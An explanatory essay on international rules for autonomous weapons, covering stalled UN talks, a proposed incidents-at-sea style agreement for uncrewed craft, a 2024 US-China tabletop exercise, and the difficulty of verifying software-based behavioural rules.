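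More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a binding treaty within a year, but Russia blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American opposition.

China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. The weapon had to be impossible to stop once it had started, which comes close to describing Leys's submersibles. It also had to kill indiscriminately and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations, so the ban would cover almost nothing that armies are known to use.

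The talks are mainly about the law of war. The convention's full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". Travers (2026) previewed the conference in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* by asking what it would mean for the protection of civilians, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* attributes the growing calls for regulation or a ban to ethical concerns. The debate does touch on escalation. Blanchard reports in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers are considering whether rules should also cover security concerns. A 2023 resolution of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, mentioned an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, but such resolutions do not bind states.

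Rules written to protect civilians could also reduce the danger of escalation. A limit on how long a weapon may operate, for example, would protect fishing boats and shorten the period after a ceasefire in which the weapon could still attack. But the law of war does not require a state to give its rival time to think.

The mandate's value depends partly on whether a non-binding text can change what armed forces do. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued before the conference that debate had become stuck on a false choice between a treaty and nothing, when guidance or political declarations can also influence behaviour and prepare the ground for later law. That is plausible for testing and training, which militaries want anyway, but less so for limits that would deprive them of an advantage in battle. Because the text needs consensus, the states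 that most want to keep that advantage can block it.

### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to avoid hampering the other navy's formations, stop simulating attacks on its ships and signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. The agreement did not limit the ships either side could build or deploy. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, which kept many disputes away from political leaders.

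Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US-Chinese talks about incidents at sea. It would mainly help each side tell an accident from an attack. After a collision, officers who already knew each other could compare recorded tracks before ministers publicly blamed anyone. The agreement could also make signals clearer if it defined what a certain light or manoeuvre by an uncrewed boat meant.

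If the agreement included minimum distances, it could also give people a little more time:

*time to react = distance between the craft ÷ speed at which they approach each other*

Distance rules are more useful at sea than in the air because boats give their operators more time to respond. Two boats 2 km apart, heading towards each other at 15 metres a second each (about 30 knots), would meet in 67 seconds. Two aircraft flying at 200 metres a second each would meet in five. The aircraft would have to stay nearly 27 km apart to give their operators as much time as the boats' operators have, which would be impractical over a small group of disputed islands.

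An agreement of this kind does not guarantee that dangerous incidents will be prevented. The United States and China set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998, and three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained them.

### The 2024 tabletop exercise

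Some existing rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting a lookout, and others cover only ships and aircraft with people aboard. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, drew up several alternatives, from a unilateral US statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China. He and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, then asked a group of experts to test them. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the exercise.

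In the scenario, set six years in the future, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea. Both powers had large forces of uncrewed submersibles, boats and aircraft. Remote operators controlled some of these craft, and AI controlled others. Even when the link works, a remote operator can perceive only part of what is happening around the craft.

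The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused them or accepted them and then broke them. Shugart gives several reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on Beijing and shape any later negotiations. Predictable American craft would also remove one source of confusion, much as a careful driver has fewer accidents even among reckless ones.

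The driving comparison works well for collisions, which neither side wants, but less well if China provokes an encounter on purpose, because a reckless driver is not usually trying to learn how the careful one will react. The conclusion is also a judgement by invited experts, and Breaking Defense does not report any comparison of the same crisis with and without the rules.

In a simple model of a flash war, one side can stop the escalation by acting alone and showing restraint. But restraint puts that side at a disadvantage, so a government is more likely to accept a rule that keeps its forces at a distance than one that requires them to hold fire.

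### Verification, disadvantage and software updates

The usual objection to rules on autonomous weapons is that nobody can verify them, which is a serious problem for a ban or a promise to keep people in the loop. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone looks the same whether or not its software requires a person's approval. Rules about behaviour are easier to check, because the other side's radar can show whether a boat kept 2 km away. The 1972 agreement worked without inspectors for this reason.

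A navy would find it harder to prove after an attack that a malfunction caused it. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its software every month, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the program. After an incident, it could show investigators the program and let them recalculate the code. A match would prove that the navy had not rewritten the program since publishing the code, but not that the boat had been running it.

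Rules can also put the side that follows them at a disadvantage. If China knew that American boats always gave way at 2 km, it could use its own boats to push them out of a channel. Shugart's reply that the United States would give up little is convincing for rules against collisions, but weaker for a rule against firing first, because, as Breaking Defense notes, naval history and Chinese doctrine both emphasise the advantage of the first strike. A government could reduce this disadvantage by stating that its rules apply only until fighting begins, but the two sides might disagree about when fighting had begun.

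A state could also follow the rules for years, then load different software when a crisis begins. A country that wanted to exceed treaty limits on battleships needed years to build more, but a software update can take minutes and leave nothing for satellites to see. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct faults. It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms change substantially, but a rival cannot observe that review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it.

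Crewed warships have a similar weakness, since an admiral can change a captain's orders with one radio message. The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted because both navies wanted to avoid collisions, though either could have broken it at any time. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had sailed into Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed. Neither side fired, and the agreement stayed in force. Rules for autonomous craft would likewise be more useful against accidents than against an attack a government has planned. A government that wants a rival to believe its boats cannot attack at short notice could build them without room for a weapon, because building a new hull takes much longer than loading a software update.
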